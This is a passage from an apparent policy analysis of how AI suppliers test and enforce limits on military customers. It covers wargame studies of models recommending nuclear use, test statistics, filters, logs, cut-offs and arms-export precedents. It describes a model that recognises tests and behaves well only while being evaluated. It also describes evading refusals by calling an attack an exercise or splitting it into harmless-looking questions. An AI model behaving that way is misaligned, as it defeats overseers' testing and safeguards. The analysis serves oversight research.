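Nearly half the games would then include nuclear use, even though any single answer would look restrained. The rest of the gap must come from the scenarios, the rules and the wording. A supplier that promised to withhold any model recommending nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of answers would release GPT-5.2 after the CSIS test but withhold it after Touchent's, so the promise means little unless the supplier also specifies the test.

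### Leaders and advisers

One objection is that no state would let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so a game in which a model starts a nuclear war might be weak evidence about any system a government would really deploy. Payne agrees that nobody proposes giving a model that decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of it.

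But models also advise the people who decide. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, and a president with sole authority to launch still chooses among options that somebody else has prepared. The results from Touchent and from Jensen and colleagues are more relevant to this use than Payne's, because their models were asked for advice, while Payne's acted as leaders.

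Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs of the same question gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. This inconsistency matters more for an adviser than for a player in a game, because an officer who asks once can't tell whether another run would have given different advice. Models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though the researchers caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

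The reply shows that a model's tendencies could matter, but not how much. None of these studies included a human who decided whether to act on the model's advice. An experienced commander might ignore a reckless suggestion, or might trust it too much because the software had answered her last ten questions correctly.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs a model through n simulated crises and it never breaks the condition. If the true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

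(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1 per cent. A model with a higher rate would break the condition at least once in more than 95 per cent of 300-run tests, so the developer can reasonably rule out a rate above 1 per cent, but not one just below it.

A model that advises an army might face thousands of decisions. At a rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 of them is

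1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.99996.

Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require a violation rate of about 1 in 100,000, and showing this would take about 300,000 runs without a violation. Jensen and colleagues collected fewer than 48,000 answers from each model across all nuclear subjects. If a human reviewed every recommendation, most violations would be bad advice that nobody followed, but the supplier would then be relying more on the reviewer than on the test.

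The formula also makes test results look better than they are when the test repeats questions. A developer might get 300 runs by asking about 60 crises five times each. If the model always gave the same answer to a given crisis, there would be only 60 independent observations, and the bound would be 5 per cent.

The bound also holds only for situations like those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in 30 Japanese-language runs of the version in which its side was already winning, which gives an upper bound of about 10 per cent. In the same scenario in English, it launched in 40 per cent of runs. When Touchent told it to do all its reasoning in English, the figure rose to 93 per cent. A supplier that tested a system in one language would learn very little about the risk of selling it to an army that works in another.

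A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The UK institute noted that awareness of the simulation may have influenced some of Astra's behaviour. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nothing is real, or hold back because it expects to be graded. A supplier should worry more about the model that holds back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognises 95 per cent of tests and never breaks the condition when it does, but breaks it 5 per cent of the time otherwise. Its violation rate under test is then only 0.25 per cent, and it has a 47 per cent chance of getting through 300 runs without a violation. In use, where nothing looks like a test, it would break the condition once in every 20 decisions. More runs of the same kind would help little. The developer needs tests that the model cannot tell from real work, which are hard to design when the scenario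 is a crisis that ends in nuclear war.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will escalate catastrophically in military use. That is correct if verifying means proving that it never will. Tests are much better at catching bad models than at certifying good ones, because a single violation disproves "never" and 29 violations in 100 tests are clear evidence of a bad model.

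### Withdrawing a condition

Even a well-designed test binds a company only while the company keeps the rule attached to it. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic introduced a new version of its policy that dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a serious case for the change, because if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But the exception weakens the pledge most in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to cut corners. Nobody has a significant lead in such a race, so if every developer adopted the same rule, none of them would have to pause. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly allowed the company to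 adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The Department of War needed Anthropic's agreement to delete the company's two exclusions, but Anthropic could delete its own pledge without asking anyone. The chief executives of both companies have since called for slower development across the industry, which would make such promises easier to keep but would not stop a company from rewriting them.

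### What governments test

Governments have some part in testing before release, but little power to stop a release. The UK institute that examined GPT-6 Astra depends on developers to give it access voluntarily and cannot block a model. In 2024, the US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before release.

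The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and to test them adversarially, by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The developers still do the testing themselves. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the ones that might recommend a first strike.

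A government has more control when it is the customer. The Department of War requires tests of both Claude and autonomous weapons before it uses them. But a buyer tests mainly for what it wants. If commanders want a surprise attack, a model that plans one well would pass their tests. A supplier that wants to know whether its model recommends striking first will have to write and run that test itself before handing over the weights.

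## Enforcing a condition while the system is in use

Even a thoroughly tested model can do something its supplier ruled out, because the customer chooses what to ask of it. Once the model is in service, the supplier can enforce its conditions through refusals trained into the model, filters that block requests, logs, staff on site and the power to cut off access. Most of these work best on machines that the supplier controls, but military customers often want to run the model on their own machines.

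### Refusals and filters

A trained refusal depends on what the model reads in the request and any attached files. An officer who wants help with a surprise attack can call it an exercise. She can also ask separate questions about fuel, radar coverage and flight times over the course of a day, and no single question will look like an attack.

The developer decides what a model refuses, though a large customer can bargain over it. According to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the Pentagon wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates". This can be reasonable, since a military doctor who asks about nerve agents needs an answer that a commercial model might withhold. But a model trained to refuse very little will also stop few violations.

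Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, so a state that relies on refusals to reassure its rivals might have to show that nobody has altered the model since its release, as Patell and Guest point out. A supplier has the same problem with a copy on a customer's isolated network. On a drone, refusals may not apply at all, because a model that only marks trucks in a video feed receives no orders to refuse.

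A filter is usually a separate, smaller model, called a classifier, that scores each request and answer and blocks those above a threshold. Because the filter is separate, the supplier can update it without retraining the main model, but anyone who runs the main model on their own machines can leave the filter out.

Filters also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most of the requests they flag can be legitimate. A military customer might send a million requests a day, of which ten break the condition. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everything else will flag about 1,010 requests, and only nine or ten of them will be real violations. If the filter blocks every flagged request, it will block about a thousand legitimate ones a day. The supplier can raise the threshold to block fewer legitimate requests, but more violations will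 then get through.

Google appears to have given up much of its control over its safety filters. Its classified contract allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no power to control or veto lawful use, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that the company had also committed to modify the filters at the government's request.

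### Logs, staff and suspension

Auditors can find patterns in logs that no single request shows, such as thousands of profiles of Americans built one at a time, but only after the requests have been made. If surveillance goes on for months, an auditor who finds it in the third week can still protect people. A first strike, however, will usually be found in the logs too late to prevent it, and the auditor may not even be able to prove who intended what. Armed forces prepare plans for many wars they never start, so a plan of attack dated before the enemy moved is weak evidence of a decision to strike first.

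Staff on site can notice things that software misses, such as a real date on a supposed exercise, but they are too few to read a million requests. The supplier pays them, but the government grants their security clearances and decides which rooms they may enter. An engineer who discovers a violation in a classified programme may break the law by telling a manager who has no clearance.

A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can close a customer's account within minutes, but it needs another source of information to detect a breach first. Closing the account would end a surveillance programme that depends on the model, but it would do little about a first strike that is over in a few hours, except deny the customer help with the next strike.

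| Protection | On a classified cloud | On an isolated network | On an edge device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Remain in the model, but the customer may demand a version that refuses less | The customer's engineers can retrain them away | The same, and many device models take no requests |
| Filters | Work only if the supplier or a host it trusts runs them | The customer can leave them out | The device may lack the computing power |
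| Logs and audits | The customer or host may withhold them | The supplier needs an inspection to see them | They may be lost with the device |
| Staff on site | May not be free to report what they see | Can work there only if the customer admits them | Nobody is present during the mission |
| Suspension | Works only if the supplier controls the servers or the accounts | The supplier cannot do it from outside | The supplier cannot do it during the mission |

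### What Anthropic could see

Claude Gov shows that little of these protections may remain on a classified system. The limits on its use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means, see how the department used the model, or read the monitor's risk scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the company's part in deployment ended when it provided the model to the department or to a prime contractor.

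Anthropic's executives supplied most of this evidence, and the company had a reason to stress how little control it had. The department had called it a security risk partly because it might interfere with Claude during a war. But the department had an equally strong reason to prove the opposite and offered no evidence that Anthropic could access a deployed model, so the findings are fairly reliable.

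Without logs, a supplier has to ask people how its system is being used. An unnamed Anthropic executive once asked a company that supplies the department with software about Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's competence, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to it. The department later cited the executive's question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. A supplier that expects this reaction may stop asking, which would leave it with almost no way to discover a breach.

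Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Anthropic's chief executive still does not know what role, if any, Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

### What OpenAI says it can see

OpenAI claims to have much more control under its own agreement with the department. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on edge devices, and keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that the department respects its limits, partly by running and updating classifiers. OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke it.

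On paper, this design is stronger than Claude Gov's. OpenAI criticises other laboratories for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, and the court's findings suggest that this criticism fits Anthropic's arrangement quite well. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that OpenAI staff could not point to the clause that supposedly banned analysing bulk data. The article suggests that OpenAI's strongest argument may be its control of the safety stack.

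No outside body appears to have checked OpenAI's claim. "Independently" seems to mean that the company can check without relying on the department, not that a third party can check the company. The contract clauses OpenAI has published do not include its discretion over the safety stack, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department has agreed to it in binding terms. In a useful check, people with security clearances would send forbidden requests to the real system and count how many were not blocked. Even a good result would not show what happens after an analyst copies an answer into another program.

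OpenAI also argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons under this contract, because such weapons would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a good connection can receive instructions from a model in a data centre, and a cloud model can choose targets before a weapon takes off. The restriction covers only the models supplied under the contract. The open-source OpenAI model that appeared in a military trial of drone swarms needed no connection to the company.

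### Models that follow laws or treaties

If the supplier cannot monitor how a customer uses a model, it might train the model to follow a legal rule wherever it runs. In 2025 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed law-following AI, systems designed to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. Maas and Olasunkanmi proposed a similar idea for treaties the same year.

A law-following model and an "all lawful uses" clause set much the same limit, but they differ in who applies it. Under the clause, the department's lawyers will normally decide what the law permits, at least at first. A law-following model would judge each request itself as it arrived, and might refuse an operation that those lawyers had approved. The developer could avoid this by training the model to accept the government's legal opinion, but the model would then prevent little that the lawyers had not already forbidden.

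First strikes are especially hard, because the developer would have to choose one side in the legal dispute over imminent attacks and train the model to follow that side's reading of the law.

Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that defines how a developer intends its AI to behave. The United States has already pledged to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Patell and Guest think the text could have some value as a signal even if American officials could easily bypass it, and more value if institutional rules made it hard to remove.

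In the most ambitious version, every American AI system would always refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the forbidden action very hard or impossible. The systems would have to refuse reliably, and rivals would have to believe that the United States had no secret models without the restriction.

The guarantee would also have to carry over to the next generation of models, since AI systems already help to build their successors. Each system would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same restriction. Patell and Guest warn that this could be dangerous even if it worked. A restriction that preserves itself would take away some of developers' ability to correct a model's goals when they discover a mistake, and someone could use the same technique to lock in a malicious rule.

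### Turner's framework

Turner wrote the most detailed public proposal for enforcing conditions on government customers. While still at Google, he wrote 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules for the company to use in its negotiations with the Pentagon. He later published a general version, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

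The framework sets two limits. A human must exercise real control over each decision to use force, and the government may not use the company's AI to build profiles of people from bulk data unless it already has specific grounds to investigate them. Work that touches either limit must run on the company's cloud, or on the customer's premises with a permanent connection to the company. Either way, the company continues to monitor use and must be able to suspend service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe a violation has occurred. If the customer obstructs the monitoring, the company suspends service within 15 days unless it regains access.

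Customers with isolated networks or edge devices would get reduced models, for tasks such as translation or predicting when equipment needs repair. The company would try to remove the abilities needed for targeting and profiling. Turner accepts that a determined customer might restore these abilities, so he aims only to make that more trouble than it is worth. A customer that could easily get a capable general model elsewhere would have little reason to restore them.

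Licences for the reduced models would last 12 months. On an isolated network, though, the files would still work after the licence expired unless a technical lock disabled them, so a customer willing to break the contract could go on using the models.

Before the company signed a contract that might involve targeting or profiling, a review body of seven senior staff would examine it. At least four members would come from AI research, two from teams that work with defence or public-sector customers and one from outside AI research and engineering. Two or three would hold top-secret clearances and write unclassified summaries for the others. The framework treats these summaries as the company's own documents, which the government cannot classify, but a government might well dispute that.

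The body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule it, but the company's AI staff would receive a yearly report on how often this happened. It would have decision-making power only over the monitoring and suspension systems, which the company could not weaken without its approval.

This relies heavily on executives caring what their employees think, and Turner's own account gives some reason to doubt that they do. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to reject classified AI contracts, and Google signed one anyway. The framework would give employees better information than they had then. Someone assigned to a project could ask whether it complied, and could decline to work on it if leadership had overruled a finding against it.

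The framework would allow many first strikes. It exempts automatic defences against weapons already in flight from its requirement for human control over each engagement. A footnote excludes preemptive strikes and attacks on launch sites from the definition of defence, so an attack on parked missile launchers would need human control. But officers in charge who exercised that control and chose to attack first would comply with the framework.

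No company appears to have adopted it, and according to the framework, no major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable. Turner writes that he sent the proposal in April 2026 to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they never did, and news of Google's deal with the Pentagon broke on 27 April. He then resigned, which the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) also records. Google may have had reasons that Turner did not hear.

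### A model that may refuse in battle

Armed forces have good reason to dislike these controls. A commander who plans around a model needs it to work when the fighting is worst, and a refusal or a suspended account at that moment could lead to deaths. An enemy might also break into the supplier's systems and cut off the service.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, objected in a memorandum of 2 March 2026 that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's limits. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's lawyers later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery.

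The fear of a remote shutdown applies much more to OpenAI's design. OpenAI says it runs the safety stack and can update the classifiers while the department is using the model. A supplier that can block forbidden requests can also block permitted ones, by mistake or on purpose, so the military's objection grows stronger as enforcement improves.

Advance testing gives officers some warning of what a model will refuse. The prompts used to test each new Claude model for the department imitate real work. Because the deployed model does not change, a refusal that appears in testing is likely to appear in use, and officers can plan around it. The Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Test results are a less reliable guide when the supplier can update filters at any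 time, unless the customer can test each update before it takes effect.

Testing cannot rule out surprises, however. If 3,000 realistic prompts produce no wrongful refusal, the customer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. A headquarters that sends 500 requests a day at exactly that rate would still have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal each day:

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39.

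In most of these cases, an officer would spend a minute rephrasing the question. For tasks where a minute's delay matters, the headquarters would need a second model or a person ready to take over, as it would for any equipment that can fail.

When Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to stop using Claude, he allowed up to six months for the change, which suggests that a sudden cut-off would have been disruptive. A supplier could promise similar notice before suspending a model, but a customer that had broken the condition would then keep the model for up to six more months. Turner proposes that if immediate suspension would endanger personnel, the company could restrict only the capability at issue while it investigates.

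The two sides can also agree on exceptions. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to one of its limits if the department telephoned for permission when the need arose. He took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. If his account is accurate, the offer was badly suited to war, since an intercontinental missile can arrive in about half an hour and nobody should spend part of that time waiting for a supplier's permission. An exception written into the contract beforehand, such as Turner's for defence against incoming weapons, avoids the call, but the parties have to foresee the emergency. A supplier that grants broad exceptions to cover unforeseen emergencies may leave very little of the original condition.

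## Cutting off supply after a condition is broken

A supplier that discovers a breach can rarely take back what it has delivered, so the usual penalty is to stop delivering more. Under a long-standing law, the United States sells weapons only for listed purposes, one of which is legitimate self-defence, and a country that uses them for anything else can lose further supplies. This law is the nearest legal precedent for a condition against striking first.

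### The Arms Export Control Act

The other purposes on the list include internal security and collective action consistent with the UN Charter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients*. Agreements with individual countries can be stricter. In 1952, Israel promised to use American equipment only for such purposes and not to "undertake any act of aggression against any other state".

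Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the procedure has six steps.

1. Before a sale, the buyer agrees not to use the weapons for any other purpose without the president's consent. Since November 1999, every new agreement must also reserve a US right to verify credible reports of misuse.
2. If the president receives information that a substantial violation may have occurred, he must promptly tell Congress.
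3. The president then determines in writing that a violation occurred, or Congress does so by joint resolution. The president can veto the resolution.
4. The country loses American military credits and loan guarantees. If it used the weapons for a forbidden purpose, it also loses cash sales and deliveries under earlier contracts.
5. The president can keep the cash sales and deliveries going by certifying that a halt would significantly harm US security, unless Congress has passed its own resolution.
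6. The country becomes eligible again when the president determines that the violation has ceased and accepts its assurances that it will not recur.

A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of weapons or the gravity of the consequences, so a single air raid may qualify. The Act doesn't define "legitimate self-defense", so the president or Congress decides whether an attack was justified. This leaves the decision with the supplier, whereas in OpenAI's contract the recipient writes the policy that sets the limit. But the supplying government may badly need the ally it is judging.

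Presidents have avoided the third step. The Congressional Research Service found that neither a president nor Congress formally determined that a buyer had committed a substantial violation from 1976, when Congress overhauled the law, until at least 2012. Presidents instead reported that a country "may" have done so, and sometimes suspended deliveries under a separate power. Every government-to-government sales contract lets the United States suspend it in "unusual or compelling circumstances" if the national interest requires, and the secretary of state can revoke a commercial export licence without notice. A president who uses these powers can punish an ally without accusing it, and resume deliveries without first getting its promise to behave differently.

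### Six suspensions

The Congressional Research Service describes six occasions on which the United States suspended some supplies.

| Use of American weapons | What the United States suspended | When |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey in Cyprus, July 1974 | New credits and major new cash sales | Late July to 17 October 1974 |
| Turkey, by act of Congress | Military sales, credits, aid and deliveries | 10–30 December 1974; again from 5 February 1975; partly lifted in October 1975 and ended in September 1978 |
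| Indonesia in East Timor, December 1975 | New contracts, but not deliveries already under way | Until July 1976 |
| Israel against Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Delivery of 14 F-16 and two F-15 aircraft | June to 17 August 1981 |
| Argentina in the Falkland Islands, April 1982 | Deliveries promised before October 1978 | 30 April to 24 September 1982 |
| Israel in Lebanon, June and July 1982 | New exports of cluster bombs | 19 July 1982 to November 1988 |

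Turkey suffered the heaviest penalty. It had landed troops in Cyprus after a coup there, and claimed that a 1960 treaty gave it the right to intervene. In mid-August 1974, while the first suspension was in force, it launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island. Congress and President Ford disagreed about whether Turkey had substantially violated its agreement with the United States, and Ford used two waivers to delay the embargo. When the embargo took effect, Turkey halted American operations at bases on its territory, including posts that monitored the Soviet Union. Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus.

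The Osirak raid was a preventive attack, which makes it the best test of a condition against striking first. Three days after the raid, Secretary of State Haig told Congress that Israel may have broken the 1952 agreement. The suspension of deliveries lasted about ten weeks, and Israel eventually received all 16 aircraft. Israel kept the planes that had flown the raid, and in July, before the suspension ended, Israeli aircraft bombed Beirut. Within days of the raid, Prime Minister Begin had declared that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, and in 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria.

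The law has also become more favourable to such raids. According to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), the purposes it now authorises include preventing the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which the 1952 agreement did not mention. A government that bombed a reactor today could cite that purpose, though its own agreement with the United States might still be narrower.

The cluster bomb ban lasted longest but covered only one type of weapon. The Reagan administration was concerned that Israel had used these bombs, which scatter many small explosives, against civilian targets. The siege of Beirut went on for another month after the ban. The ban may have limited Israel's use of cluster munitions in the years that followed, but Israel used them in Lebanon again in 2006, some American and some its own. The State Department again told Congress that Israel may have violated its agreements.

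In 1985, Israel bombed the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis. The Reagan administration, which had suspended aircraft deliveries to Israel after the Osirak raid, called this raid "understandable as an expression of self-defense" and found no violation, although the wording of the agreement had not changed.

No suspension in these cases persuaded the recipient to reverse what it had done. Argentina left the Falklands because British forces defeated it, and Indonesia stayed in East Timor until 1999. The cases are good evidence that late and partial suspensions do little to undo an attack, but weaker evidence about deterrence. If a government wanted to attack but held back for fear of losing American weapons, there was no violation to report, so it is not on the list.

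### Finding misuse of supplied weapons

An invasion of Cyprus is hard for a government to miss, but smaller breaches are easy to overlook. Officials at American embassies count missiles by serial number and check the seals on their containers. They can tell from this whether a missile is missing, but not what an air force bombed last month. GAO found in 2022 that this monitoring was not designed to identify weapons used for unauthorised purposes.

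By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking 158 possible violations of all kinds, while the State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. Many of the incidents were minor, such as lost night-vision devices, so the comparison may make the State Department look more lenient than it is. But officials could not show that, for most of the incidents, they had assessed whether a report was needed. For 76 of them, the tracking system had no information on the progress or findings of any State Department investigation. Twelve came to light through news reports or social media.

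GAO also examined 12 incidents in detail, chosen as illustrations rather than as a representative sample. While these were under investigation, the United States approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved. In one case, a country may have been using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the State Department found no violation because the sale agreement had not clearly defined the limits on its use. A supplier that leaves such limits vague may lose the right to object before it investigates.

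### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A cloud company can close an account faster than a government can stop a shipment of aircraft, but it may know even less about what the customer is doing. In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and further work by an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service. The company acknowledged it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds.

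On 6 August The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a later Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner. Officers could play back and analyse the calls of an entire population. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

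The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages without listening to any calls, and found evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian for reporting based partly on sources with information that the company could not access under its privacy commitments. Microsoft presumably had many of the same business records during its earlier review, but it seems to have recognized what they showed only after outsiders told it what to look for.

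Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, says that Covington's later work did not change the findings. The summary does not state outright that the ministry broke the terms, but sources told The Guardian that Microsoft had privately told Israeli officials it had. Like the presidents who reported that an ally "may" have violated an agreement, Microsoft acted without publicly declaring a violation. It also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed.

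Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, probably before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military replied to The Guardian. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes an average of about 106 gigabits per second, which is heavy but possible for a large data centre.

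According to Lawfare, Israeli military officials said that the unit had backed up the data before losing access and that operations had not been harmed. They had an obvious reason to play down the harm. But Ynet's *Microsoft’s ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported that transferring the data, adapting to a new platform and training staff could take months. The two accounts are partly compatible, since copying files is much quicker than rebuilding the tools that search them.

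Microsoft could have cut the unit off on the day the article appeared, but it would have been punishing a customer because of a news report it had not checked. The evidence was already public, so the customer had seven weeks to prepare. A private investigation would have given it less warning.

The cut-off was also narrow. The campaign group No Azure for Apartheid welcomed it but complained that Microsoft had disabled "a small subset of services to only one unit" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, translation and other services.

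In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left the company. Microsoft had been investigating whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), which cites the Israeli newspaper Globes. The summary published the next month does not mention his departure, but it promises a review of how Microsoft handles employees' security clearances outside the United States, closer checks before national security contracts, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. Local employees with clearances may be the people best placed to discover a breach, but they may also be forbidden to report it or feel loyal to the customer.

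### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google may have given up the power that Microsoft used. In 2021 they won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to Israel's government and military. In October 2025 the Guardian reported, based on leaked documents, that the companies cannot suspend or withdraw Israel's access even if Israel violates their terms of service. They also agreed not to restrict how government agencies, security services and military units use their clouds, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

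If the report is accurate, the companies still have usage policies but cannot enforce them against this customer in the usual way. Israeli officials also planned for pressure from foreign governments. According to The Wire, another reported clause requires the companies to secretly warn Israel through coded payments if a court or government makes them hand over Israel's data and forbids them to say so. Both companies deny legal wrongdoing, Android Authority reported, but the ban on suspension could still exist, because a supplier can lawfully agree not to suspend a customer.

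It is also unclear whether the Nimbus terms would protect Unit 8200's archive. Ynet described the military's own cloud system as separate from Nimbus, and the unit might have bought Amazon's services under another contract with different terms.

Microsoft was the only one of the three large cloud companies without a special agreement with the Israeli government and defence ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. By May 2026 defence units had reportedly moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The Jerusalem Post expected the ministry to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of the year. Some of this shift might have happened anyway, since Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender in 2021. But a cut-off gives other customers a reason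 to demand a contract that forbids cut-offs, and a large government can usually find a supplier willing to sign one.

### Starlink near Crimea

Ukraine had no comparable alternative to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX can choose where Starlink terminals will connect. In 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones that relied on Starlink towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore.

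Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on. He said that Ukraine had made an emergency request to extend it, and that he had refused because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions on Crimea prevented SpaceX from activating the service without government approval. Isaacson accepted that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage was already on, and corrected his account.

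According to Musk, SpaceX declined to expand a service and did not withdraw one. A supplier can normally refuse an expansion without accusing anyone of a breach. The drones failed either way, but a commander can plan around a known boundary much more easily than around one the supplier may move during an attack.

Russia had already invaded, so an attack on Sevastopol would not have been a first strike. Musk was applying his own limit on escalation, which was not in any published contract from the time. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had hired SpaceX to provide Starlink in Ukraine. That arrangement gave the US government more say over the service.

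Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in areas including part of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to its sources, the order was carried out and disconnected at least a hundred terminals. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

A later cut-off, in February 2026, is better documented. At Ukraine's request, SpaceX began to restrict service in the country to registered terminals, which disconnected many that Russian forces had been using without permission. Ukraine had seen the terminals on Russian drones and could supply a list of its own terminals, so SpaceX did not have to work out who was using each one.

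### What the recipient loses

Whether the threat of a cut-off deters a breach depends on how long the recipient would have to do without. Let T be the number of months it needs to find a substitute, D the length of the cut-off and s the number of months it can continue on what it already has. The time without supply is then

min(T, D) − s,

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force has spare parts for 12 months and needs 18 months to find another supplier. A permanent cut-off would leave it short for six months. A ten-week suspension, like the one after Osirak, would only delay its new aircraft. A cloud customer without a backup has no stock, so s is zero. If it can move to a competitor in three months, it goes without service for at most three months, however long the original supplier withholds it.

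The recipient will also consider the chance that the supplier discovers the breach and acts on it. If that chance is one in four, the expected loss is six weeks for the air force and about three weeks for the cloud customer. A government that believes its survival is at stake will probably accept either loss. A supplier can raise the chance by making misuse easier to report, as Microsoft has tried to do for its employees. It has less control over T, because competitors decide whether to take the customer.

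A supplier also loses something when it cuts off supply. The United States lost the use of bases in Turkey, and Microsoft lost some of its defence work in Israel. But Microsoft also faced pressure from employees and investors, and possible legal trouble in Europe, if it did nothing. Without such pressure, a company might find it easier not to investigate, especially if a government might retaliate, as the United States did against Anthropic merely for insisting on its conditions.

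### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has no service to cut off. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone who accepts the licence can download, forbids military uses, warfare and espionage. If a user breaks the licence, Meta may terminate it, and the user must then delete the model. Meta has no way to make a foreign army do this or to check that it has.

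Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers had used an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence and operational decisions. Two of the three institutions involved belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The breach became public because the researchers had published an academic paper about the work that June. An army that kept its work secret could have used the same model without Meta learning of it.

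ChatBIT may not have been very useful. The researchers had trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. Meta called the use unauthorised, but argued that a single, outdated model mattered little when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. This is a reasonable point about the military balance, but it gives no reason to think that the licence restrained anyone.

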